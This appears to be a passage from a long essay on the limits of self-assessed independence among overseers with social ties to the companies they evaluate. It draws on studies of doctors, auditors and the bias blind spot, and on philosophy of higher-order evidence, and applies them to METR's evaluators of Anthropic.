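To show that a doctor's denial is mistaken, researchers need to know what that doctor prescribed. In *The effects of pharmaceutical firm enticements on physician prescribing patterns*, Orlowski and Wateska (1992) came close to knowing this. Drug companies had offered doctors all-expenses-paid trips to two symposia at popular holiday resorts, each connected with a particular drug. Both drugs were intravenous, so only hospital patients could receive them, and the pharmacy's inventory records showed their use. The researchers tracked those records for 22 months before each symposium and 17 months after it. They also interviewed ten of the doctors invited to each trip.

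Average use of one drug rose from 81 units to 272, and of the other from 34 to 87. Large hospitals nationwide showed no comparable change over the same period, so a general rise in the drugs' popularity is unlikely to explain the increases. Most of the doctors who went had believed that such a trip would not change their prescribing.

The increase is striking, but the records give only hospital totals, so they don't show which doctors changed their prescribing. A few of the doctors who went could have produced the whole increase, or colleagues who stayed at home could have copied them. In either case, many of the individual denials would be true. The doctors also chose to attend, and the Cato Institute's *Uncertain Diagnosis* raises this objection to studies of this kind. A doctor who went because the drug already looked promising could truthfully say that the trip had no influence.

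Very few researchers have compared what people say about being influenced with those same people's records. *Contact between Doctors and the Pharmaceutical Industry, Their Perceptions, and the Effects* (Lieb and Scheurich, 2014) does this for doctors in Bavaria, where the association that handles their insurance claims held a year of prescribing data for each participant. The researchers emailed 1,386 doctors, and 160 (11.5 per cent) completed the questionnaire. Asked on a graded scale how often sales representatives influenced their prescribing, 6 per cent answered "frequently", 36 per cent "occasionally", 42 per cent "rarely" and 16 per cent "never". Whether most doctors admit or deny being influenced therefore depends a good deal on how the researcher words the question and whether "rarely" counts as an admission or a denial.

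Those answers barely predicted how the doctors prescribed. Doctors who said they were occasionally or frequently influenced wrote 1.2 prescriptions per patient for patented brands and spent €219 per patient on them. Those who said "rarely" or "never" wrote 1.1 and spent €226. None of the differences was statistically significant at the strict threshold Lieb and Scheurich had set to account for their many comparisons.

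Doctors' answers to other questions were a better guide to how they prescribed than their answers about influence. Doctors who thought representatives usually gave them accurate information spent €44 per patient on brand-name drugs that had cheaper generic versions because their patents had expired. Doctors who trusted the information less spent €31. Where a generic was available, it accounted for 83 per cent of spending among doctors who never attended company-sponsored courses and 76 per cent among those who did.

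The study still can't show that the doctors who denied being influenced were wrong. Once Lieb and Scheurich allowed for the number of patients, doctors who frequently saw representatives prescribed much like those who saw them less, so there may have been little influence to notice. Doctors who admitted influence mostly prescribed slightly more branded drugs, and a larger sample might have found that self-reports carry some information. Few studies have run this obvious test, and more of them would put the second premise on firmer ground.

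Some of the denials in these surveys may also be dishonest. Steinman's questionnaire was confidential and Korenstein's was anonymous, so respondents had little to gain from lying, but people like to look good even to strangers. Mooney and colleagues warn that this desire could have made their respondents sound more critical of industry than they are. It could also lead a doctor to condemn free meals and then deny being influenced by them.

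A denial may also be true in the sense the doctor intended. "Influenced" can sound like an accusation, and a doctor who learned something useful from a representative and acted on it might honestly reject the word. Some of the general practitioners interviewed for *GPs' perceptions of their relationship with the pharmaceutical industry* thought that these contacts would improve their prescribing, or would not affect it "negatively". If the doctors in the Bavarian data had taken "influenced" to mean "led astray", those who trusted the representatives' information should have admitted influence less often than the sceptics. But 46 per cent of them admitted it, against 39 per cent of the sceptics, a difference well within chance. This result doesn't support that reading, but the sample is too small to rule it out.

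The same ambiguity would affect the METR evaluator's statement that Anthropic's offices have had no influence. The evaluator might mean that nothing has changed, or that everything that changed did so for good reasons.

### Reasons that work on people who reject them

If most doctors accept that gifts can bias them, something must still make the gifts feel acceptable. In *Because I'm Worth It*, Sah and Loewenstein (2010) tested one possible explanation, that doctors feel they have earned some free things through years of hard training. They randomly assigned 301 residents in paediatrics and family medicine to one of three versions of what was presented as a survey about quality of life and values.

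In the control group, 60 residents answered questions about accepting gifts first. Another 120 began with questions about their sacrifices: hours worked, hours slept, salary and debt. The remaining 121 answered the same questions about sacrifices, then said whether they agreed with a statement that some physicians think stagnant salaries and rising debt justify accepting gifts from drug companies. The share who found gifts acceptable was 21.7 per cent in the control group, 47.5 per cent among those reminded of their sacrifices, and 60.3 per cent among those also shown the justification.

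Only 37.5 per cent of residents accepted that justification, even though the researchers counted "neither agree nor disagree" as acceptance. Those who accepted it were tolerant of gifts in all three groups. The reminders and the suggestion had their large effect on the residents who rejected it. Sah concludes in Carnegie Mellon University's *Bad Medicine* that a justification can help people rationalise their behaviour even when they consciously reject it.

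That conclusion holds even though the residents who rejected the justification differed between groups. Those who saw it straight after the sacrifice questions were more likely to accept it (47 per cent, against about 31 per cent in the other groups), so the ones who still rejected it were more stubborn. One would expect them to be stricter about gifts than those who rejected it in the other groups, but they were more lenient.

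The experiment measured only opinions about gifts and did not track whether residents accepted gifts or which drugs they prescribed. Because most residents called their working conditions acceptable and rejected the argument, Sah and Loewenstein infer that the residents were unaware of the effect. But Sah and Loewenstein did not ask them whether the earlier questions had changed their minds. An AI evaluator who had turned down a company salary might similarly come to feel entitled to smaller benefits, though nobody has tested this.

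### Why looking inward does not help

The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed students a filmed interview with a university instructor who had an unfamiliar foreign accent. Some students saw a version in which he was warm, and others saw one in which he was cold. Those who saw the warm version later rated his accent as more pleasant. The students did not realize that his manner had affected their opinion of the accent, and confidently claimed the reverse, that the accent had made them like or dislike him.

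The students knew that they liked the man and his accent, and they supplied a cause that seemed plausible. Pronin's chapter *The Introspection Illusion* (2009), in *Advances in Experimental Social Psychology*, uses this experiment to introduce people's tendency to treat introspection as good evidence about the causes of their own judgements. A person who looks inward for a bias that works unconsciously will not find it. If they were trying to be fair, they will find good intentions, which look like evidence of fairness.

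Pronin argues that people tend to see themselves as less biased than others, a tendency called the bias blind spot, because they judge themselves by what they find when they look inward and judge other people by what they do. In *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004) accept that vanity may also contribute, but doubt that it is the whole explanation.

Pronin describes an experiment (Pronin and Kugler, 2007) that separates the two kinds of evidence. Participants took what they believed was a test of social intelligence, and the experimenters told them all they had done badly. The test-takers thought aloud about whether the test was any good, rated its validity, and then judged whether their score might have biased the rating. Observers saw the score and the rating and judged the same thing. As usual, the observers saw more bias than the test-takers did.

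The observers judged bias by behaviour, and saw more of it in test-takers who had been harsher about the test, with a correlation of 0.48. The test-takers' opinions of their own bias were only weakly related to how harsh they had been, and that correlation, 0.17, was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, on people's habit of rating themselves above average, the correlations were 0.34 for observers' judgments and 0.09 for people's judgments of themselves.

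Half of the observers also heard a recording of the test-taker thinking aloud, but it made no difference to how much bias they saw. Only 3 of the 27 test-takers had said anything to suggest they might be biased. When the researchers asked new groups of observers about the recordings, a large majority thought they were genuine. The observers gave little weight to what the test-takers were thinking, even though they didn't suspect them of lying.

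An overseer's long, conscientious account of searching for bias may therefore be little better evidence of impartiality than a short denial. The overseer can search honestly and find nothing because the influence left nothing to find. However, the experiment doesn't show that observers can identify which individuals are biased. A harsh opinion of a test might be correct, even if it comes from someone who scored badly. An earlier experiment had varied the scores and found that people who did badly thought less of the test than people who did well, so the group as a whole was biased. It is harder to tell which members were biased, and the observers may often have got it wrong.

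People also seem to define "bias" differently depending on whom they are judging. Pronin and Kugler asked students whether being biased at a roulette table after four reds in a row would mean thinking that black must be due or placing an unusually large bet on black. When the gambler was "you", 68 per cent chose the thought, compared with 42 per cent when the gambler was someone called Linda.

People can notice some of their own biases through introspection. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) asked travellers at San Francisco airport how prone they were to various biases compared with the other travellers there that day. The travellers rated themselves less prone to most of the biases, such as taking credit for successes and explaining away failures. But they rated themselves about as prone as others to biases that people can catch themselves in, such as cheering themselves up in hard times by thinking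 of those who are worse off.

In a later experiment on politics, students in California said how they would vote on proposals that researchers had randomly linked to the Democrats or the Republicans. The party label heavily influenced their choices. Those who had consciously thought about their party's position were more willing to admit the influence than those who had not.

The third premise is too strong if it means that people never detect influence by introspection. An evaluator who thinks "if we publish this, they may not invite us back" has noticed a motive and can report it. Kwak's cultural capture would be much harder to detect by introspection, because trusting a colleague or deferring to a famous researcher feels like ordinary good judgement.

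Feelings are not a reliable warning either. In another experiment that Pronin describes, students at a selective American university read about a supposed plan to penalise applicants from the north-eastern United States. Of these students, 91 per cent opposed the plan, and those from the Northeast were no more opposed than the rest. But the plan annoyed the north-easterners, and they took their annoyance as a sign that they were biased. They rated themselves as less biased when the experimenter mentioned that the questionnaire's purple paper had been irritating people. This result was only just statistically significant, so it deserves less confidence than the others. If it holds, people judge their own bias partly by how irritated they feel, and an overseer with a pleasant tie, such as a friendship at the company, would not have that signal.

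The basic finding has held up better than many in social psychology. *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) reports preregistered replications of two of the 2002 experiments, with 969 participants in all. Participants again rated themselves as less susceptible to bias than others.

### When the role itself biases the judgement

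Most of these experiments concern everyday biases, but an overseer has the more specific problem of judging a dispute fairly while having a stake in it or working for someone who does. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of participants the materials from a real lawsuit over a road accident, in which the plaintiff wanted $100,000. One participant played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what a judge had awarded and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

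When participants knew their roles before reading the materials, plaintiffs guessed about $18,500 more than defendants on average, and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and 6 per cent failed to settle. The evidence and the bonus were the same in both cases, so most of the difference must have come from how people read the evidence once they knew their side. A person can't easily undo that afterwards by deciding to be fair.

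Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, studied this question in auditors, whose job resembles that of an outside evaluator of AI models. They recruited 139 professionals from one of the four largest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five accounting cases that the rules did not clearly settle and decided whether the company's figures were acceptable. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outsider considering investing in it.

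Each auditor judged five cases. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, and those working for the investor 21 per cent. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. These effects are small, but they came from a single line in a hypothetical exercise, with no client to meet and no fee to lose. The auditors also had unusually strong reason to be alert to bias. They had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias", and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, a firm that had collapsed after a criminal conviction. Several worried that its fate reflected badly on them.

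The auditors did not say whether they had noticed any bias. To study whether people notice it, Moore and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 112 members of the public. Each group of four had a buyer and a seller of a fictitious company, and an agent advising each of them. The agents first advised their clients on the price, then wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. They were told to make this valuation as impartial as possible, and they earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of $14 million, the company's value according to eight professors of accounting and finance. Afterwards the researchers asked the agents how much their roles had influenced their private valuations.

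| Average private valuation, in $ millions | Seller's agents | Buyer's agents | Actual gap | Gap the agents put down to their roles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment varying the agents' pay | 17.6 | 9.8 | 7.8 | 1.0 |
| Experiment varying how well agents knew their clients | 16.5 | 11.3 | 5.2 | 1.8 |

The last column is the sum of how far the seller's agents thought they had gone too high and how far the buyer's agents thought they had gone too low. The agents did notice some bias, rating their own at 4.6 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10, in the first of these experiments. But when they estimated its size, their figures accounted for only about an eighth of the actual gap in that experiment and about a third in the other.

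They also had little sense of whether their answers were right. In the experiment on acquaintance, agents could bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure. Of all the agents, 57 per cent took the bet, but only 25 per cent had valuations that close.

This is the most direct evidence for the second premise, and it suggests that the premise should be reworded. People with a tie often notice that it has affected them, at least when someone asks how much and promises privacy, but they estimate the effect at a fraction of its real size and then correct for too little. An overseer who says "I've probably become slightly sympathetic, and I allow for it" may be making the same mistake as these agents.

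Agents on a fixed fee had nothing to gain from favouring their clients and could earn a few dollars for being accurate, but their private valuations were still biased towards the client. Moore and colleagues found no significant difference between them and agents whose pay depended on the price. They suggest that people who are paid to take a side can tell themselves they did it for the money, while people without that excuse are more likely to come to believe what they said. However, with 56 agents spread over six conditions, the experiment could have missed quite a large effect of pay.

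The test of personal relationships was weaker still, because the "personal" contact was only a few minutes' chat about home towns and hobbies, which is not much like having friends at a company for years. Agents who never met their clients leaned towards them by $1.4 million on average, and those who had met them by $3.5 million. The difference was not statistically significant and could easily have arisen by chance in so small a sample.

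An important difference between these agents and METR's staff is that the agents had the job of helping one side, while an evaluator's job is to find fault. If people absorb the outlook of the role they're given, an evaluator might become too suspicious of the company. Whether an evaluator's judgement shifts for or against the company probably depends on whom they feel answerable to from day to day. Moore and colleagues point out that auditors know their clients personally, whereas the investors who rely on an audit are strangers. The six METR employees likewise share an office with the people they assess, while the public that depends on their findings is elsewhere.

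### Intelligence, professional pride and training

AI evaluators tend to be clever and well read, and many of them know the research on bias better than most doctors do. But intelligence doesn't seem to help people see their own bias. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, tested students on a set of well-known reasoning errors and asked how prone they and others were to each. Students with higher cognitive ability had blind spots at least as large as everyone else's, and slightly larger for several of the errors. They were no less prone to these errors, so their ability didn't justify rating themselves as less biased than others. Students without a blind spot didn't make fewer errors either, which suggests that acknowledging a bias, even accurately, may do nothing to remove it.

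Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, developed a questionnaire to measure the size of a person's blind spot and found that it was largely unrelated to intelligence or general personality. People with larger blind spots paid less attention to advice and gained less from training meant to reduce bias. Nearly everyone had a blind spot to some degree, and only one of 661 adults claimed to be more biased than the average person. In the surveys of doctors, the gap between self and others could conceivably exist even if everyone were right. These 661 adults can't plausibly all be right, because that would require one extremely biased person to pull up the average.

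Professional pride may make matters worse. Sah (2023) argues in *How Should the US Federal Government Oversee Clinicians' Relationships With Industry?* that people who are sure of their own impartiality may accept more conflicts of interest and guard against them less. Sah's example is a hearing in 2000 at which executives of the big accounting firms, including Arthur Andersen, said professionalism allowed their staff to stay objective. A year later Andersen was caught up in the collapse of its client Enron. A single firm's downfall can't show that pride caused the bias. The experiments on auditors and agents are better evidence that good intentions are not enough to prevent bias.

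Training can change what people say about themselves. Pronin and Kugler had students read an article called "Unaware of Our Unawareness", about experiments in which people misjudged the causes of their own behaviour. In what they took to be a separate study, those students rated themselves as no less biased than their classmates, while students who had read something irrelevant rated themselves as less biased, as people usually do. *A follow-up study on the effects of an educational intervention* found that medical students in Turkey who took a course on dealing with drug companies became more aware that they could not fully resist promotion, and more likely to reject the idea that pens and mugs are too trivial to matter.

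These changes in belief are evidence against the claim that the blind spot is incurable, but it's less clear that they change anyone's judgement. Sah warns that training might only convince people that others are biased, and Babcock and Loewenstein saw this in their mock lawsuit. They told some participants about self-serving bias before the negotiation, but the plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses stayed as far apart as before, and the pairs were no more likely to settle. These participants got better at predicting that their opponents' guesses would be biased, but they did not apply the warning to themselves.

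A different instruction worked much better. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, told participants that people tend to overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and had them write those weaknesses down. The share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35 per cent to 4 per cent, and the gap between the two sides' guesses shrank from about $21,800 to about $4,700. An evaluator could likewise write down the strongest evidence against a conclusion that the company would welcome. This would help only with evidence the evaluator has seen, and the evaluator would still decide which objections were strong.

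## What a person can conclude about their own independence

An evaluator with friends at the company under review might have read the research on doctors, auditors and the bias blind spot, searched honestly for any sign that the friendships have affected a judgement, and found none. Psychologists can describe what people in this position usually believe, but what the evaluator ought to believe is a question for epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief.

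### Self-assessment as a diagnostic test

Asking overseers whether they are independent is useful if those who have shifted towards the company tend to answer differently from those who haven't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of every 100 overseers with ties to the company have shifted towards it. If 85 per cent of those 60 sincerely say they are independent, and 95 per cent of the other 40 do, then 51 shifted and 38 unshifted overseers report independence. Since 51 is about 57 per cent of 89, a report of independence lowers the probability of a shift only from 60 per cent to about 57 per cent.

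Other invented numbers give these results, still starting from 60 per cent:

| Shifted overseers who report independence | Unshifted overseers who report independence | Probability of a shift after the report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 95% | 57% |
| 85% | 100% | 56% |
| 50% | 95% | 44% |
| 20% | 95% | 24% |
| 5% | 95% | 7% |

Even if every unshifted overseer judged themselves correctly, the result would barely change. Self-assessment becomes informative only if far fewer of the shifted overseers report independence, which would require people to usually notice their own capture. If only 10 per cent of overseers had shifted, a report of independence would still lower the probability that the person making it had shifted only to 9 per cent.

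If most shifted overseers also feel independent, that feeling is no better as evidence for the evaluator than their sincere report of it is for a stranger. The evaluator can look directly into their own mind and the stranger cannot, but the report already puts the feeling into words. On these numbers the evaluator should also put the chance that they have shifted at 57 per cent, unless they have other evidence, such as a history of findings that the company disliked.

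Asking people more precisely how far their role has shifted their judgment might produce more admissions. When researchers asked this in the valuation experiments, the agents admitted to part of their bias. But these admissions are useful only if people whose judgment has not shifted admit to less. In the Bavarian survey, doctors who admitted being influenced prescribed in much the same way as doctors who denied it.

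### Evidence about one's own reasoning

A medical resident diagnoses a patient after 36 hours awake, then learns from a nurse how long it has been. The resident should become less confident in the diagnosis until they have rechecked it, even though the hours awake have no bearing on the patient's disease. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen, 2010) uses this case to introduce evidence that bears on a conclusion by casting doubt on the reasoning behind it. For an overseer, the research on ties is higher-order evidence. It bears on how far an overseer with ties should trust their own view that a particular AI model is safe, though it contains nothing about whether the model is safe.

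Another of Christensen's examples comes closer to the overseer's position. A person solves a simple logic puzzle and then learns that their coffee contained a drug that affects four in five people. Those affected feel normal, get almost every such puzzle wrong, and express extreme confidence in their answers. The person may be immune and may have solved the puzzle correctly, but Christensen thinks they should still become less confident in their answer. It would be unreasonable for them to bet heavily on it, and wrong to prescribe a dose of medicine based on similar reasoning without asking someone to check it.

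Someone who has taken a drug that makes susceptible people answer wrongly might argue that their answer is plainly correct, so they must be immune. An overseer might similarly argue that the company's safety case is sound and that they judged it sound, so their friendships haven't misled them. A susceptible person would say the same with equal conviction. The argument's fault is that it relies at full strength on the reasoning that is in doubt, though Christensen points out that it isn't circular in the usual sense, since none of its premises assumes immunity. Christensen's remedy is to "bracket" the doubtful reasoning, or set it aside at least in part, when judging one's own reliability.

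An evaluator who learns that their friendships may have affected their judgment can't rely on their own sense of how strongly the evidence supports their conclusion, even though the evidence is the same as before and may support it just as strongly. If they had instead learned that the company showed them only its best test results, they could ask for the rest and reason about the larger set as well as ever. Second opinions are worth having because a colleague without the friendships could read the same files and trust the result. Redactions matter so much for the same reason, since readers without ties can't make up for doubts about the evaluators if they can't see the evidence.

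Bracketing makes the immune person give up a correct answer. Likewise, an overseer who never shifted has to hold a sound conclusion less firmly than the evidence warrants. Christensen accepts this loss because the same caution protects people who have made a mistake, and nobody can be sure they haven't.

People disagree about how much confidence to give up. Christensen has talked to people who would be at most 20 per cent confident in the puzzle answer, people who would remain fully confident, and people in between. Several philosophers, including Thomas Kelly, think a person facing disagreement may still give their own reasoning some weight.

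Overseers should discount their own judgement according to how much ties usually distort it. The drug ruins nearly every answer a susceptible person gives, but ties usually have much smaller effects. In the experiment on auditors, those working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, and those working for an investor 21 per cent. If the investor's auditors were neutral, and working for the company only turned refusals into approvals, then the company's auditors would have given 21 of every 29 approvals anyway. A company auditor who knew this should have become less sure of an approval, especially a close one, but would have had no reason to discard it. The right discount could be smaller, because the investor's auditors may have been too strict because of their own role.

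### When disagreement looks like bias

A critic might tell the evaluator, "You only think this company is careful because your friends work there." Philosophers call this a debunking argument, an attempt to discredit a belief by pointing to its cause. But the cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. *You just believe that because* (White, 2010) gives the example of someone who believes a friend's baby is a boy because they remember that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes and supports the belief. Similarly, an evaluator who has watched friends at the company cancel a launch over a failed test has a reason to think them careful, though merely liking them would not be one.

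Some philosophers argue that the thought "I would believe otherwise if I had grown up elsewhere" can be higher-order evidence against a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the example of a religious upbringing. An evaluator can have the same thought about a different employer or circle of friends. The thought proves little on its own, because someone who had never studied statistics would also have judged the files differently. To discredit the evaluator's judgment, a critic has to show that the influence would have favoured the company whether or not the company deserved it.

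Overseers can also dismiss their critics as biased. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) examines when doing this is reasonable. In an example borrowed from Christensen, you think Kirsten played much better than Aksel at a school music contest, and the man beside you thinks the opposite. Then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion because fathers tend to favour their children, a reason that doesn't depend on your own view of the performances. Ballantyne adds that the father might be a professional contest judge trained to avoid favouritism. You would have to look for facts like that before dismissing him, and people who feel sure of their own objectivity seldom do.

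Before dismissing a critic as hostile, an evaluator needs evidence that the hostility distorts this kind of judgement, and needs to check whether the same objection applies to themselves. If strong loyalties discredit the critic, they may also discredit an evaluator with friends at the company.

An accusation of bias is often weaker evidence of bias than it seems. *Bias* (Kelly 2022) defines objectionable bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard. Suppose an evaluator regularly finds companies' safety cases adequate and a critic regularly finds them inadequate. If the evaluator is right, the critic keeps departing from the evidence in one direction, which fits Kelly's definition. The critic can reason the same way about the evaluator, so each has grounds to call the other biased without knowing anything about the other's psychology. Kelly uses this account to explain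 why accusations of bias so often lead to counteraccusations, and why people who share our views look less biased to us.

When a critic calls an evaluator captured, or an evaluator calls a critic prejudiced, they may simply be disagreeing. The charge is more credible if it rests on something both sides could check, as SE Gyges's complaint about METR's social ties does.

Kelly also thinks that a person who is in fact unbiased is generally in a stronger position to stand firm when others disagree. A review of Kelly's book *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects with the example of Truenorth, a man who has a reliable inner compass but no evidence that he has one. At a party, he is blindfolded and spun around, and he points north correctly ten times, but nobody tells him his results. The reviewer argues that Truenorth is no more rational in trusting his sense of direction than a person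 who guesses. Even if Kelly is right, the point gives overseers little help, since a captured overseer would claim the same right to stand firm. Truenorth would have good reason for confidence if someone told him his results, but an overseer rarely gets such clear feedback.

### Correcting a judgement with the same judgement

An evaluator who accepts all this and decides to allow for bias must then judge how large the bias is, whether the allowance is enough, and whether that second judgement was fair. The friendships could affect each of these judgements, so every check needs another check.

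Ballantyne compares the situation to flying at high altitude, where a lack of oxygen can impair a pilot's reasoning even though it still feels perfectly sound. Early in the twentieth century, the physiologist J. S. Haldane and colleagues studied the condition by pumping air out of a steel chamber. Two of them planned to spend an hour inside at the lowest pressure they thought safe. Onlookers saw that they were blue, shaky and barely able to stand, and let air back in. One of the subjects wrote indignantly that "some bastard has turned tap", and the handwriting became legible again as the pressure rose.

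Ballantyne argues that a pilot who may be short of oxygen needs a check that the altitude doesn't affect, such as an oxygen detector. The pilot then needs no further check, provided they can still read the detector. In the altitude chamber, the people outside had to notice the problem and act on it. The comparison suggests that an overseer should prefer checks that require as little fresh judgement as possible. For example, counting the tests a model failed is safer than deciding whether the failures were serious.

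People who try to remove their own bias usually fail, according to psychologists who study such attempts. Ballantyne draws on work by Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke, who argue that a person may be unaware of the biasing process, unable to control it, mistaken about what biases people, or not motivated enough to correct the bias. Any one of these is enough to make the attempt fail. Wilson and Brekke are pessimistic even about trained psychologists who know the research.

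In *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, Kelly goes further and argues that introspection is necessarily an unreliable way to tell whether one is biased, and that even God could not have made people reliable at it. He also argues that a person's social environment can make them biased even when all their internal thinking works impeccably. An evaluator who hears mostly from company staff might weigh everything they hear with perfect care and still reach a slanted conclusion, and inspecting their reasoning would not reveal the fault. The claim about necessity is controversial, and in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) Kelly grants that the credibility of his claims depends in some ways on further empirical research. But the case against self-assessment needs only the weaker claim that introspection fails for human beings as they are.

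### Overcorrection

An evaluator who can't measure a bias might adjust their judgment in the opposite direction. Suppose an evaluator scores a company's safety practices out of 100, and there is a 60 per cent chance that friendships have raised the score by 10 points and a 40 per cent chance that they have had no effect. Subtracting 10 points would make the score right in the first case and 10 points too harsh in the second. Statisticians often square errors so that large ones count for more. By that measure, the best correction is 6 points, and any correction above 12 is worse than none.

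An overseer cannot find either the 10 points or the 60 per cent by introspection. People tend to underestimate their own bias, as the agents in the valuation experiments did, so an overseer who relied on introspection would probably correct too little. An overseer who mainly wants to prove their independence may correct far too much, because harshness feels like integrity. Readers could not then tell whether an adverse finding came from the evidence or from the overseer's worry about their reputation.

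Sometimes a person cannot correct for their own bias. Christensen discusses Andy Egan and Adam Elga's example of a man who reliably chooses the wrong way at difficult turnings, even when he goes against his first inclination. Egan and Elga advise him to suspend belief about which way to go. An overseer can similarly step aside, as a judge does in a case that affects them personally. This is harder for one of six evaluators with rare access to a company, because a replacement would need the same access and might soon become friends with the same people.

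### Whether the argument discredits everyone

Critics of AI companies have ties too. One may have built a reputation on attacking the companies, another may work for a competitor, and a third may belong to a movement that treats any favourable finding as betrayal. If ties undermine confidence and nobody can check for bias by looking inward, no one seems worth listening to. Pasnau (2020) sees bias, disagreement and the limits of self-trust as a route to a general scepticism that is hard to escape.

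This worry has a good answer, but the answer limits how much the argument can prove. The person in the drug example has a specific reason for doubt, since four in five people who take the drug go wrong. "Everyone has biases" is a much weaker reason, and because it applies equally to evaluators and critics, it can't show whom to trust. The argument is stronger when someone has a known tie of a kind that researchers have found to shift judgement. A critic who earns money or standing from accusations has such a tie, so readers should discount that critic's conclusions as well.

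The evaluator with a 57 per cent chance of having shifted can still give their own judgment some weight, because they may know more about the model than anyone outside the company and may have shifted only a little. Doubts about the person also hardly matter when the evidence is overwhelming. Ballantyne cites the philosopher Peter van Inwagen on members of the Flat Earth Society. Some of them are clever and know about the photographs from space, but nobody has to reconsider the shape of the Earth because they disagree. Similarly, if a model plainly fails a safety test, an evaluator with friends at the company can report the failure with confidence. The doubt matters most for open questions, such as whether an ambiguous result counts as a warning.

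Ballantyne also warns that people sometimes overestimate how biased others are. A critic who assumes that every friendly contact corrupts an evaluator needs evidence for that assumption too.

### What an overseer can do alone

Before starting work at a company, an evaluator can write down which results would lead to which conclusions. Another of Christensen's examples supports this. On Sunday, a scientist is confident that a certain experimental result would support a hypothesis, and would still do so if somebody drugged the scientist on Monday morning. If the scientist learns on Monday of both the result and the drug, they can no longer trust their sense of what the result means, even though Sunday's judgement was sound. Perfect memory of that judgement might remove the doubt. Real people's memories are imperfect, and a drug could distort them as well, but a dated note avoids that difficulty.

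In the mock lawsuit, the two sides' guesses were much closer when participants read the evidence before learning their roles. This is experimental evidence for committing to a standard before forming ties to the company. An evaluator who already has friends there can no longer do that, but writing the standard down before the results arrive still makes it harder to lower afterwards. This works best for results the evaluator can foresee, and poorly for evidence as ambiguous as much of what METR saw at Anthropic.

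An evaluator can also imagine that the same files came from a rival company where they know nobody, and ask whether the files would still be convincing. This is a version of what psychologists call "considering the opposite". Ballantyne reports that such techniques are among the best available, but that considering the opposite can backfire, because the more people try to argue against their first judgement, the more they may convince themselves it was right. Concrete instructions seem to work better, as they did when participants in the mock lawsuit wrote down the weaknesses in their own case. So the evaluator should probably write down the questions they would ask the rival, and then ask the real company those questions.

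The exercise can only detect unequal treatment. The review of Kelly's book describes a basketball referee who makes the same wrong call against both teams. An evaluator who trusts every AI company too much would also pass, and someone with friends throughout the industry might well be that trusting, so an imaginary chemical manufacturer would make a better comparison than another AI developer. Some differences in treatment are also justified if one company has a record of honest disclosure and the other doesn't.

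Finally, the evaluator can ask a critic to predict the verdict in writing, and leave the prediction unopened until the verdict is final so that there is no temptation to prove the critic wrong. If a critic who knows the evaluator's ties but not the confidential evidence keeps predicting correctly, the evidence may be making little difference. One correct prediction means very little, and even a good record is possible when the evaluator is fair. If nine in ten companies deserve a favourable verdict, a critic who always predicts one will be right nine times in ten. Correct predictions are more informative when the critic expected leniency that the public evidence wouldn't justify.

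The evidence for this technique is indirect. In the mock lawsuit, warning people about bias helped them predict it only in their opponents. This is a reason to ask someone else, even a hostile critic, to look for one's own bias. The critic may be too cynical, but written predictions would also reveal that, because a cynic would keep predicting leniency that did not occur.

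## Evidence from bank supervisors, drug advisory committees and economists

Researchers could detect the influence of lunches on doctors because Medicare publishes prescription counts for hundreds of thousands of them. Nobody has such a record of verdicts on AI companies. The fourth premise requires that the findings about doctors also apply to AI overseers. Whether they do depends on how similar the two kinds of work are, and on what happens in professions that lie between them.

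### How judging an AI company differs from prescribing

Capture is harder to detect in AI evaluators than in doctors, because an evaluator may publish only a handful of verdicts, while a doctor makes the same sort of choice many times a year. To have a good chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in the auditor experiment, a researcher would need about 450 verdicts with the tie and 450 without it. Making fewer verdicts may also weaken capture a little, since an evaluator can spend weeks on each one and show it to colleagues, whereas a doctor choosing an insulin has a few minutes.

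No guideline settles how much evidence of danger should stop a company from releasing a model, so an evaluator has more room to lean towards the company than a doctor, who can compare many choices with a guideline. Research on sponsored studies suggests that this room matters. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) pooled 25 years of medical reviews of industry sponsorship and found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.4 times as likely as others to report a statistically significant result in the sponsor's favour. Among observational studies, where researchers choose what to compare and what to adjust for, the odds were 22.4 times as high. The difference was much smaller in randomised trials, which leave researchers fewer such choices. The 22.4 figure may partly reflect which studies companies decide to fund, but the contrast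 with randomised trials suggests that capture should be stronger where the standard is vague.

Events seldom show whether a judgment about AI risk was right. Suppose an evaluator puts the chance that a model causes a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 when the evidence supports 1 in 100. In 99 cases out of 100 there is no catastrophe, and the evaluator looks correct. This lack of feedback hides capture and probably strengthens it, because people rarely correct errors they never hear about.

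Overseers mostly hear about errors that hurt the firms they oversee. Zingales (2014), in *Preventing Economists' Capture*, describes a model by the economist Leaver in which regulators know that a firm will expose any mistake that hurts it, but that a mistake in its favour is likely to go unnoticed. When in doubt, they therefore prefer to err on the firm's side. An AI evaluator whose false alarm delayed a launch would presumably hear about it from the company within days.

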